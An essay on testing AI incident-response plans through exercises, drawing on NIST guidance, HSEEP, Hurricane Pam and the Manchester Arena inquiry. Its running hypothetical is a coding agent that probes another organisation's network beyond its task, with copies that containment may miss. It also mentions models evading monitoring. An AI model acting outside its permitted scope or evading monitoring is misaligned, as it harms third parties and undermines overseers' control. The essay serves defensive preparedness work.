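# Testing AI incident-response plans with drills and exercises under realistic stress

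## What an AI incident-response plan contains and how exercises test it

An AI incident-response plan assigns the tasks, decisions and deadlines for responding when an AI model, or someone's use of it, goes wrong. Its structure comes mostly from cybersecurity. An exercise is any rehearsal of the response, whether people talk it through or carry it out, and the methods for running one come from cybersecurity and emergency management. Organisations hold exercises to check the assumptions in an untried plan, such as that a phone number still works, that an engineer can stop a running model, and that the manager on duty is allowed to give the order.

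### One alert, followed through the plan

Suppose that at 02:40 on a Sunday a monitoring system raises an alert at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models. A coding agent (a language model that runs commands and uses software tools over many steps without a person approving each one) has been repairing failed software tests on the company's research cluster. For the last six minutes it has also been probing addresses on another organisation's network. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out what should happen next for cybersecurity incidents in general. It is the current incident-response guide, SP 800-61 revision 3, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

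The alert is the detection step. It depends on someone having logged the agent's network traffic, written a rule that flags probing, and kept the log where the agent cannot edit it. Nelson and colleagues also advise organisations to monitor their security tools for tampering and to have software filter events first, since there are far too many for people to read. At this stage the alert is only an event, which Nelson and colleagues define as anything observable that involves computing assets. It becomes an incident when someone declares it one, using criteria the organisation wrote beforehand.

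The on-call engineer has to find out whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. A colleague may have asked the agent to test that network. To rule this out, she needs a written record of what the agent had permission to do and access to its activity log from home. Triage can also begin with a report from outside the company. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to take seriously a caller who claims that one of their systems is attacking his, and a developer might well learn of its agent's behaviour that way.

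She then asks for help. The NIST guide distinguishes escalation, which brings in more people or changes the time frame, from elevation, which brings in higher management. She needs both for the Sunday alert, and both depend on an up-to-date contact list, deputies for people who do not answer, and a channel that works when the company's chat system is down.

Somebody must now choose whether to cut the agent's network access, end that one agent, or pause everything that runs on the same model. That person needs a decision right, meaning recognised authority to act without further approval. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may keep authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services, and they expect the written policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. If only a vice-president may pause a training run, responders must wait until they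 can reach the vice-president.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading before anyone removes its cause. To contain it, the engineer revokes the agent's credentials and ends its processes. She relies on the stop command working on a busy cluster and on knowing about every copy of the agent. Responders who check only the obvious machines may underestimate the incident and let it continue unseen elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment steps while ensuring that people can still select and perform them by hand.

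Notification covers several audiences with different needs: the parties helping with the response, the affected organisation and any regulators, the press, and other companies that might face the same problem. The owner of the probed network, for example, wants to know what the agent reached, but there may be nobody who knows at 04:00. The plan also has to specify who tracks the legal deadlines and when each one starts.

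Recovery returns systems to normal operation, usually by restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines and changing passwords. For an agent, someone also has to decide whether the same model may be used again, with which permissions, and who must approve it. Review ends in an after-action report, which records the findings and the corrections to be made. Recovery often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as people identify them. The guide's earlier edition, from 2012, treated response as a separate cycle run by a separate team, which was realistic when incidents were rare and usually over in a day or two.

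The new edition of NIST's guide no longer includes detailed instructions, because techniques change too fast and differ too much between organisations. An AI developer that follows the guide still has to write and test its own procedure for stopping an agent.

### Which incidents the plan has to cover

A frontier developer plans for at least three kinds of incident. A customer may misuse a deployed model, for example to run a hacking campaign. A thief may copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model may also act outside its permitted scope, as the agent did on Sunday night.

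Theft of model weights resembles incidents that security teams already know, in which an intruder takes a valuable file, but the team cannot get the weights back afterward. Misuse is less familiar because the attacker is a customer using the product, but responders still have a person to identify and an account to close.

An agent outside its scope fits the *definition* of an incident well enough. NIST's definition includes any violation of security policies or acceptable-use policies, and it does not require a human culprit. The trouble lies in what the guide builds on top of the definition. All seven of its examples of incidents begin with an attacker, who floods a service, steals credentials, plants ransomware and so on. Much of the advice follows from that picture, and several parts of it work badly on Sunday night:

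- Security tools look for strangers. The agent holds valid credentials that the company gave it, and it runs on the company's own machines.
- Intelligence about the habits of known attackers says little about why a model departed from its task.
- Responders sometimes move an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment, to watch what he does. Nelson and colleagues already call the delay dangerous. With an agent that works faster than its observers can read, the danger grows.
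- Throwing out an intruder costs the company nothing it wants to keep. Stopping an agent, or the training run it belongs to, halts the company's own work, so the person deciding has a reason to wait for more evidence.
- A clean backup removes malware. An earlier copy of the model may have the same tendency as the later one.

The closest familiar case that security plans already cover is the malicious insider, an employee who abuses legitimate access. The comparison helps with detection but gives little guidance on containment, because an insider is one person working at human speed, and suspending that person does not shut down a tool that hundreds of colleagues rely on.

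### Deployment corrections and what followed

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was an early attempt at a response framework for frontier models. It assumes that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. It proposes five kinds of correction that a developer can apply after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The framework's four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and follow-up. Preparation includes setting the triggers for a correction and deciding who has authority to order one.

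Their worked case illustrates a graded response. A company raises the hourly limit on prompts to its model, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be collecting trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security centre sees the news reports and escalates the matter to the chief information security officer. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It informs customers, government agencies and industry partners, and lifts the limit again after several months of investigation.

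O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged the obstacles. Automated systems can fail quickly, a capable model may evade monitoring, and a company that withdraws a product loses money and reputation while a less careful competitor gains. They also confined the framework to models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls, which leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. The Sunday agent also falls outside the framework, because it works inside the company and has no customers. Limits on users and prompts have no effect there, so the company can only remove the agent's tools or stop it.

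*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the procedures and deadlines that governments have since added. A Chinese standards committee issued emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases from prevention to reconstruction. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. These deadlines are useful for designing exercises because organizers can time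 whether participants meet them.

The response itself has had less attention. Zhang and colleagues recommend frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability, and they place these policies in the prevention and monitoring phases. In their own fire analogy, they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. That priority is reasonable, but it leaves the response phase for others to examine.

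### Kinds of exercise

The standard American doctrine for exercises is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which emergency managers use for all hazards. It divides exercises into four types based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and three based on action (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) says the 2020 revision made this distinction clearer. The programme is still in use, and a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), requests public comment on its documentation.

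*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), NIST's SP 800-84, is an older but more detailed manual for computer systems, and the 2025 incident-response guide still refers readers to it. SP 800-84 describes a tabletop exercise as a session of two to eight hours in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and nobody touches a system. In a functional exercise, people perform their duties in a simulated environment over several hours or days. Organisers feed in injects, which are pieces of information or faults that call for a reaction. Each inject has a planned time, sender, recipient, channel and text. One example is a message that the vehicle with the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late.

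Grance and colleagues use "test" only for checks on equipment, done on live systems where possible, such as cutting the power to a server. A drill, in the sense that matters for AI developers, checks both people and equipment. People carry out the actual steps of one part of the plan, which shows whether the equipment responds as it should.

| Kind of exercise | What people do | Assumptions it can test | Assumptions it leaves untested |
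|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss a scenario | Who holds each decision right; whether roles and deadlines fit together; whether the plan covers the case | Whether tools work; how long steps take; who answers at night |
| Functional | Perform their duties in a simulation | Call lists, handovers and written procedures | How the live systems behave |
| Drill | Carry out one part of the plan for real | Whether a stop command or a set of credentials works, and how fast | Coordination with teams that take no part |
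| Full-scale | Carry out the whole response with many teams, in real time | Conflicts between teams; demands on the same few people; total time | Incidents unlike the scenario; the weight of a real loss |

For the Sunday alert, a tabletop exercise could reveal in ten minutes that two executives each believe the other has the authority to pause a training run. A drill would find that the pause command hangs, which a tabletop could not, but it might miss a conflict between the lawyers, who want the machines preserved as evidence, and the engineers, who want to wipe them. That conflict appears once both teams are working at the same time.

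Planners decide separately whether to announce an exercise. In a no-notice exercise, responders don't know the date or the content in advance. Only a small control team knows that an exercise is under way, and it can stop the exercise if a real emergency begins. Even a full-scale exercise is a poor way to measure how long it takes to reach a sleeping engineer if responders know it is coming.

### Training, finding faults and validation

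Organisations run exercises to familiarise staff with their roles, to assess and validate plans, and to identify strengths and weaknesses. Manuals tend to list these purposes together, and HSEEP describes a good exercise as a low-risk setting for all three. Grance and colleagues say that even a tabletop exercise can "validate" a plan's content. In a stricter sense, validating a plan means gathering evidence that it will achieve its aim in a real incident, and discussing the plan provides little such evidence.

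Each purpose calls for a different design. An organiser who wants to train people announces the date, explains the roles beforehand and helps anyone who gets stuck. An organiser looking for faults tests the parts of the plan most likely to break, and counts a broken step as a good result. To validate a plan, organisers should make the conditions resemble those of a real incident, avoid coaching, and set the standard for success before the start. The NIST guide supports this last step by recommending that organisers write their evaluation criteria in advance. Its advice to send participants a written invitation as early as possible, and to train staff before a functional exercise, is better suited to training. An exercise that follows this advice may be useful, but the organisation should not report it as evidence that its night-time response works.

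Finding faults in an exercise helps only if someone fixes them. According to FEMA's sheet, corrective actions should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "By 30 November the head of infrastructure gives every on-call engineer the right to pause a training run" meets that standard, while "Improve escalation" does not. Organizers can check at the next drill whether the engineers have been given that right.

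### What realistic stress means

Realistic stress consists of pressure on people and degraded conditions. The pressure comes from too little time, uncertainty, fatigue, and consequences that people will have to answer for. Degraded conditions include missing staff, failed tools, and misleading data. The engineer on Sunday night is under pressure because she has just woken up, the alert may be false, and her colleagues will lose days of work if she stops the run wrongly. Her conditions are degraded if the one person who knows the cluster is on a flight, or if the dashboard shows the agent as stopped when a second copy is still running.

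The NIST manual encourages organisers to simulate degraded conditions but is more cautious about putting people and systems under pressure. It suggests telling participants that a backup tape has failed or that the road to the backup site is closed. But it also says organisers should use enough injects to keep participants busy without overwhelming them, and should think carefully before running a live test during peak hours. This caution is reasonable because a live test can damage the service it is meant to protect, and the manual lets any member of the test team stop one immediately. However, an organisation that follows this advice won't see how its responders cope with overload, or how its systems cope at their busiest, until a real incident.

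Keeping the two parts separate also makes results easier to interpret. A rested team with a dead dashboard and a tired team with a working one can both take an hour to stop an agent, but the first team needs a second source of data, while the second needs a change to its rota or decision rights. If an organiser introduces both problems at once and the team fails, nobody can tell which caused the failure. Real incidents do combine them, though, so exercises eventually have to as well. HSEEP's advice that exercises grow more complex over time suggests testing each kind of stress on its own before combining them.

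## What passing or failing an exercise shows about a plan

In July 2004 more than 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge working out what they would do if an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. More than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Committees of both houses of Congress then investigated what had come of the exercise. Few organisations rehearse for an event that then happens almost as described, so the two inquiries are a good place to start asking what organisers can learn from an exercise.

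### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency managers had wanted a plan for this disaster since Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998. According to *Hurricane Pam*, the Senate committee's chapter on the exercise, nearly five years of delays followed before FEMA found the money in 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September. FEMA's contractor, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), had 53 days to prepare.

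Planners usually write a plan, train people on it and then hold an exercise. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, her Senate testimony, IEM's president Madhu Beriwal (2006) estimated that this takes two and a half to four and a half years. The organisers had only weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan instead.

Their scenario was very good. Researchers at Louisiana State University designed a slow-moving Category 3 storm that would flood the whole city, and IEM calculated the consequences. Beriwal later compared them with the figures for Katrina that were available in January 2006:

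| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Overtopped | Breached |
| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
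| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | Over 60,000 | 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

The two large errors, in evacuation and deaths, are related. Far more people left than IEM had projected, and Beriwal partly credits officials who had seen Pam's death toll. She had an interest in saying so, but FEMA's staff did have the projections in mind two days before landfall, when they wrote in a briefing slide that Katrina would exceed them.

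The organisers left important problems out of the exercise. In April 2004 FEMA judged the state's proposal too expensive, and state officials dropped six of its fourteen topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate's investigators that other studies and existing plans already covered evacuation, and a FEMA official recalled that the state felt it was already dealing with it. Yet FEMA itself had reported in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. With evacuation dropped, the exercise assumed that state and local governments would get these people out. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, said planners had first intended to simulate a storm that breached the levees, but chose a less severe one after the cuts.

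Planning for transport after the storm was under way, but late. At a workshop in July 2005, participants estimated that the work on buses and their passengers was less than 10% done. The head of the city's emergency office told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The participants drew up a timeline that required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. IEM delivered the draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August 2005, two days before Katrina arrived. The buses should have been in place by about then, but no level of government had arranged them.

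Small funding shortfalls had stalled other work. Organisers postponed a session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) describes a second exercise, planned for the summer of 2005, that never took place, apparently for lack of money. The workshops had not yet covered communications, security, or command and control. Nobody had trained on the draft plan or exercised it, and Beriwal told the senators that its first test was Hurricane Katrina.

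Parts of the draft plan worked. Participants had devised a relay in which boats and helicopters would carry people to the nearest high ground, and a second group would take them to medical staging areas. Crews rescued thousands of people this way, and two of the three planned staging areas opened. But the second leg needed vehicles, and some of the people rescued waited for days on dry ground without food or water. State transport officials had more success with highways. They used lessons from Pam and earlier hurricanes to revise their plan for running outbound traffic on both sides of the road, and over 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before landfall.

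Officials also disagreed about what the plan was. Some state and parish (county) officials regarded it as a contract. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, expected FEMA's help within 48 to 72 hours, and told the House Select Committee that substantial relief took eleven days. Beriwal described the plan as general guidance that state and local officials should have turned into their own detailed plans. A FEMA coordinator complained that the state had agreed to do this in six areas and had made progress in one. Even a modest drill that required someone to order the lorries would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

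The Pam exercise left officials with an accurate forecast and a partly written plan. The forecast's accuracy was no evidence that the plan would work, and it may have made the plan look more mature than it was. An AI developer can easily make the same mistake, because a detailed and plausible scenario about an escaped agent shows that a team can imagine an incident but tells you very little about whether its plan would work.

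### Response reliability

Judging a plan before a disaster requires estimating how likely each part of it is to work. Brian Jackson of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, argued this in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (2008). He thought governments mostly measured what was easy to count, such as supplies, trained staff and written plans. He proposed measuring response reliability, the probability that a response system performs as intended in a given kind of incident.

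His example is an evacuation plan that relies on one bus to empty a small apartment building. If there is a 20% chance that the bus will not run, the plan is at best 80% reliable. It could be less reliable because the driver may also fail to report, the road may flood, or the meeting point may have become a building site since someone wrote the plan. Some failures end the response, while others only slow or shrink it. A city that loses one of its four buses loses a quarter of its capacity but may still finish in time.

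Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, turned the idea into a four-step procedure. An analyst maps the response, lists the ways each part can fail, estimates how likely each failure is, and estimates how much damage it would do. They separated failures that end a response from those that reduce its capacity, and failures present at the start from those that occur at random later. They worked through the example of a chlorine gas release, and used after-action reports from real incidents to explore how often different failures occur.

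The same procedure works for the Sunday-night alert about the coding agent. The response has six steps before recovery: detect, triage, escalate, decide, contain and notify. Containment, for example, fails if the stop command misses a second copy of the agent.

Suppose that each step works 95% of the time, that all six have to work, and that they fail independently of one another. Then the whole response works with probability

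0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

so it fails about one time in four. If each step works 85% of the time, the result is 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38, and the response fails more often than it succeeds. An evaluator watching any single step would struggle to tell 85% from 95%, since both steps nearly always work.

The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, because they often share a cause, such as a power cut, a flood, or an outage in a login system that every tool depends on. How a shared cause changes the sum depends on how the parts fit together.

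When every step in a response has to work, the response is more likely to succeed if the steps' failures overlap, provided that each step's own failure rate stays the same. If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, the whole response works 95% of the time when the steps only ever fail together, and 70% of the time when their failures never coincide. If the failures are independent, it works 74% of the time, which is near the bottom of that range.

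A backup is less useful when it can fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose Jackson's building has a second bus, also with a 20% chance of not running. If the buses fail independently, both are out of action 4% of the time. If they share a depot, and flooding there causes a quarter of each bus's failures, both are out about 7% of the time. If every failure comes from the depot, both are out 20% of the time and the second bus adds nothing. An AI developer has the same problem if its backup for the stop command is another command on the same cluster, behind the same login, because a fault in either the cluster or the login could disable both commands.

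A shared cause can also lower the success rate of every step at once. A team may measure 95% for each of six steps on a Tuesday afternoon. If the real incident comes at night, with a network fault and a tired engineer, each rate may drop to 85%, which would lower the chance that the whole response succeeds from about 74% to 38%.

Jackson conceded that estimating these probabilities is hard, and most organisations would be guessing. The list of failures is still useful because organisers can use it to decide what to test. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay propose designing exercises around likely failures, partly so that the results also apply to incidents very different from the scenario. For example, a shortage of bus drivers found in a storm exercise would also matter in other evacuations.

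### How little a few passes prove

An organisation could skip the estimates and simply count results. The arithmetic here is discouraging. If a response fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* exercises in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call the 95% upper confidence bound:

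*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercises passed, with no failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

A company that passes all four of its quarterly exercises in a year can rule out very little, because a response that fails 53% of the time would still pass all four in about one year in twenty. Reaching 59 passes would take the company almost fifteen years. By then it would have replaced its models, its cluster and most of its staff, so the early results would describe a different system.

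Drilling the steps separately is faster. If each of the six steps passes 59 drills without a failure, the bound on the whole response's failure rate is also just under 5%, because the chance of seeing all those passes is the reliability of the whole response raised to the 59th power, as it would be for 59 complete exercises. This again requires independence, and the handovers between steps have to count as steps.

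The least-tested step sets the bound for the whole response. Engineers can automate a drill of the stop command and run it 59 times in a week, but if they have woken the responsible executive only four times, the bound is still 53%. Organisers should therefore use their next exercise to test the step with the fewest trials, which is likely to involve a person rather than a machine.

All these bounds describe failure in exercises, and they apply to incidents only if the exercises resemble incidents. No number of repetitions can make up for differences between the two. Jackson points out that an organisation able to move 50 people on one bus has not shown that it can empty a medium-sized city, which is the same operation a thousand times. Likewise, 59 announced drills on weekday afternoons give no upper bound on how often the response fails at 02:40 on a Sunday.

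### How far a result should change anyone's mind

A single exercise result can still be informative if sound and unsound plans tend to produce different results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a result should change confidence in a plan. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 100 of 200 response plans are sound. Before any exercise, a given plan has a 50% chance of being sound. In a tabletop exercise, 95 of the sound plans would pass, but so would 80 of the unsound ones, since people can usually talk their way through a scenario. In a more demanding drill, 80 of the sound plans would pass, but only 30 of the unsound ones.

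| (Invented figures) | Sound plans that pass | Unsound plans that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 54% | 20% |
| Hard drill | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 73% | 22% |

Of the 175 plans that pass the tabletop, 95 (54%) are sound, so the organisation has used a day of its managers' time to raise its confidence from 50% to 54%. Of the 110 plans that pass the drill, 80 (73%) are sound. A plan would have to pass six tabletops in a row for confidence to reach 73%, and each would have to be an independent test. Six similar discussions among the same people would be much weaker evidence.

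A failed tabletop cuts confidence that a plan is sound to 20% (5 sound plans among the 25 that fail), and a failed drill cuts it to 22% (20 among 90). Failing the tabletop is slightly stronger evidence against a plan, even though it is the easier exercise, because sound plans rarely fail it. A company whose plan fails a tabletop should therefore take that very seriously. The drill catches 70 of the 100 unsound plans, while the tabletop catches 20. But 20 sound plans also fail the drill, perhaps because a simulated alarm confused people in a way a real one would not, and their owners will spend time looking for faults that aren't there.

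Organisers largely control these rates. An unsound plan passes more easily if they announce the date and coach participants, as is usual in training exercises, or if they choose a milder storm or drop the hardest topic. If every plan passes, a pass is no reason for more confidence in a plan, however expensive the exercise. Managers who want good news have reason to make exercises easier, and they can do so without dishonesty through a series of reasonable savings. FEMA's decisions about Pam in April 2004 looked like savings of this kind.

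A failed exercise also shows which step broke, which is more useful than the change in the percentage. Once the team has repaired the step, the result describes the old plan, so the team needs to test the new one. But the team does have to make the repair. In Manchester, a fault that police found in a 2016 exercise was still there when a bomber attacked in 2017.

### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations sometimes write plans for events that nobody has experienced and perhaps nobody could contain, because regulators and the public expect a plan. He called these untested plans "fantasy documents" and thought their main function was to persuade an audience that experts have the danger under control.

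Clarke's cases include plans to clean up a huge oil spill in Alaskan waters, evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protect Americans in a nuclear war. The oil industry's spill plans proved hopeless when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The planners tended to liken the unfamiliar disaster to a familiar one, such as a flood, and borrow its numbers. Clarke did not accuse them of lying, and many believed what they wrote. The harm comes when others believe it too and accept a risk they would have refused had they known no one could manage the consequences.

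An AI developer is open to the same criticism if it copies its plan for a misbehaving agent from its plan for hackers. The plan would seem to rest on long experience, but that experience is with outside attackers. A successful tabletop exercise would make the plan more reassuring but, on the invented figures above, would add hardly any evidence that it would work.

Emergency planners argue that the value lies in the planning. Beriwal quoted the profession's maxim to the senators: "Plans are useless; planning is priceless." The Pam exercise partly supports her. Its workshops produced the rescue relay, the staging areas and a plan for schooling displaced children, a problem that participants discovered only during the first session. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, told the Senate's investigators that the response would have gone worse without the exercise. Nobody can check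 that judgement, because there is no comparable case without the exercise, but these ideas can be traced to the workshops and people did use them.

This does not answer Clarke's complaint, which was that people outside the planning process see only the document and treat it as protection. The benefits of planning go to the people who take part, who learn who does what and what they have forgotten, and those benefits fade as they change jobs. An unfinished plan can therefore teach its authors a lot and still be worthless as a promise to a regulator. For a frontier developer, the distinction matters most when someone cites the response plan as a reason why it is safe to train or release a more capable model. The relevant question then is when somebody last carried out each step, and how much people learned from writing the plan does not answer it.

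### What reviews of exercises have found

Research on whether exercises improve real responses is weaker than the amount of exercising would suggest. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), a scoping review of the health sector, maps the available studies without pooling their results. The benefits reported were mainly gains in participants' knowledge, confidence and sense of being prepared, usually as judged by the participants themselves. Exercises also revealed gaps in plans. Few studies followed participants into a later emergency and compared their performance with that of people who had not taken part.

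Such evidence is scarce because disasters are rare, no one assigns hospitals at random to exercise or not, and the hospitals that choose to exercise most are probably already better run. Jackson also noted that evaluators lacked standard ways to extract data from exercises that would support conclusions beyond the particular scenario. Still, asking participants how confident they feel is a poor substitute, because people who have just completed an easy exercise will feel more confident whether or not their plan is sound.

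Jackson cites a small study of American public health that shows how misleading an organisation's own account can be. Researchers asked 19 local health departments whether they had a process for receiving and responding to urgent calls at any hour, and 18 said they did. When the researchers tested them, 2 of the 19 consistently met the standard. The departments were a convenience sample, so the exact proportion means little for other departments. But even this test, which was about as simple as a drill can be, contradicted most of the answers.

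An AI developer can check its drills against real responses more often than a health department can, because its monitoring systems constantly flag small faults and raise false alarms, and each alert sets off the opening steps of a real response. A company that records how long its engineers take to triage and escalate these alerts can compare those times with its drill times and learn within months whether its drills are too easy.

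## An exercise that found the fault: Manchester, 2016 and 2017

In May 2016, Greater Manchester's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord. Unlike Hurricane Pam's organisers, who never got as far as testing their plan, Manchester's tested theirs, and the exercise exposed a serious fault. A year later, on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena, and several things that had gone wrong in the exercise went wrong again. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, devoted the second volume of its report to the emergency response.

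### The exercise at the Trafford Centre

Winchester Accord took place six months after gunmen and suicide bombers attacked Paris. The organisers staged a similar attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, as The Independent reported from the inquiry's hearings. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews responded live, so the event was close to a full-scale exercise. The danger was simulated, so no commander had to send a crew towards a real bomb. Exercises in the area also tended to leave out key staff. Deka Chambers' *Preventing and Responding to Terrorism* (2022), a barristers' summary of the inquiry, lists a failure to involve control rooms in training exercises. Control-room staff take the emergency calls and send the crews, so an exercise without them can't test whether messages get through.

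Much of the response depended on the force duty officer, the Greater Manchester Police inspector who takes initial command after a terrorist attack, directs the armed officers and tells the other services what is happening. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Saunders found the duty officer in Winchester Accord could not keep up either, particularly in the early stages. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* reports that Michael Lawlor, a fire service station manager, told the inquiry that fire and ambulance crews were expecting a call from the duty officer or a firearms commander. The other services could not get through to the duty officer to ask.

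ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) gives a different reason for the delay, a police inspector's refusal to let the fire and ambulance services in. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different fixes. An overloaded officer needs fewer tasks or more help, while an inspector who turns firefighters away needs to understand the fire service's role.

Reports of the evidence also differ on how late the crews were. ITV News and The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* put the delay at 90 minutes. A Sky News story, which Counter-IED Report reposted as *Manchester Arena inquiry*, reports that firefighters and paramedics arrived after more than two hours. With either delay, many people with treatable wounds would have died.

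### The year between

Lawlor and a colleague decided that responders from all the services needed joint briefings, which were held in January and February 2017, eight months or more after the exercise. BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack* reports that Saunders said this seemed a long time to spend on fundamental problems, and that Lawlor replied that it takes time to coordinate senior officers' diaries and develop the training. His answer is believable and would be familiar to most organisations. But briefings could only help with the part of the problem that came from ignorance, and could not reduce the duty officer's workload.

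Meanwhile, the police received a second warning in November 2016. The police inspectorate, which was reviewing forces across the country, told an assistant chief constable in Manchester that the force relied too heavily on its duty officer. The inspectorate saw a risk that this officer would be unable to cope with a marauding firearms attack (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*).

In March 2017 the services held a tabletop exercise, Hawk River, again about an armed terrorist. It was the nearest thing to a retest, and communication between the three services was still a concern afterwards. Even a good result would have shown little about how the duty officer would cope in a real attack, because nobody at a tabletop exercise has to answer thirty calls while commanding armed officers.

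The findings did not reach everyone who needed them, either. A commander named Thompson, who took over from the duty officer later on the night of the bombing, told the inquiry that nobody had informed him of the communication problems in Winchester Accord. He also had not known about the inspectorate's warning, according to Hello Rayo's *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told*. If he had known, he would have had a reason to ask the duty officer straight away which calls the officer had not made.

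### The night of the attack

The bomb exploded at 22:31 in the City Room, a foyer between the arena and Victoria railway station. The response began well. Greater Manchester Police sent many firearms officers, who quickly established that there were no gunmen in the room and guarded its entrances. Unarmed officers were already inside helping the injured. Saunders thought this start should have made it possible to get medical help to people quickly.

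The duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to a marauding armed terrorist, but did not tell the other emergency services. By 22:57 he was struggling with his several roles and was hard to reach by phone. Fire and ambulance staff could not get hold of him. The British Transport Police, who were responsible for the station, could not reach him either, their lawyer told the inquiry, according to The Independent.

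The Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), the national doctrine for joint working, require the services' commanders to meet in one place and assess the risk together, but the commanders in Manchester never did. The fire service sent its engines to a fire station three miles away to wait for more information, according to Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry*, and firefighters did not reach the arena for more than two hours.

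| | Winchester Accord, May 2016 | Manchester Arena, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Suicide bombers and gunmen at a shopping centre | One suicide bomber at a concert venue, no gunmen |
| Duty officer | Could not keep up in the early stages; other services could not make contact | Struggling within 26 minutes; hard to reach by phone |
| Shared picture | Fire and ambulance crews waited for a call from the police | Police did not tell fire or ambulance services about Operation Plato; commanders did not meet |
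| Fire service | 90 minutes late, or over two hours by one account | Over two hours late |
| Ambulance service | Police kept crews out | One paramedic in the City Room for the first 44 minutes, three in all |

People at the scene had the information that the other services needed. The police commander in the City Room, firearms officers there and the only paramedic all thought that it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Nobody asked the police commander. Most members of the other services did not notice that the firefighters were missing. Firefighters would have brought suitable stretchers. Without these, police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured downstairs on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables.

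Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived had the emergency response been better. There was a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos would also have survived. The emergency services could not have saved the other twenty.

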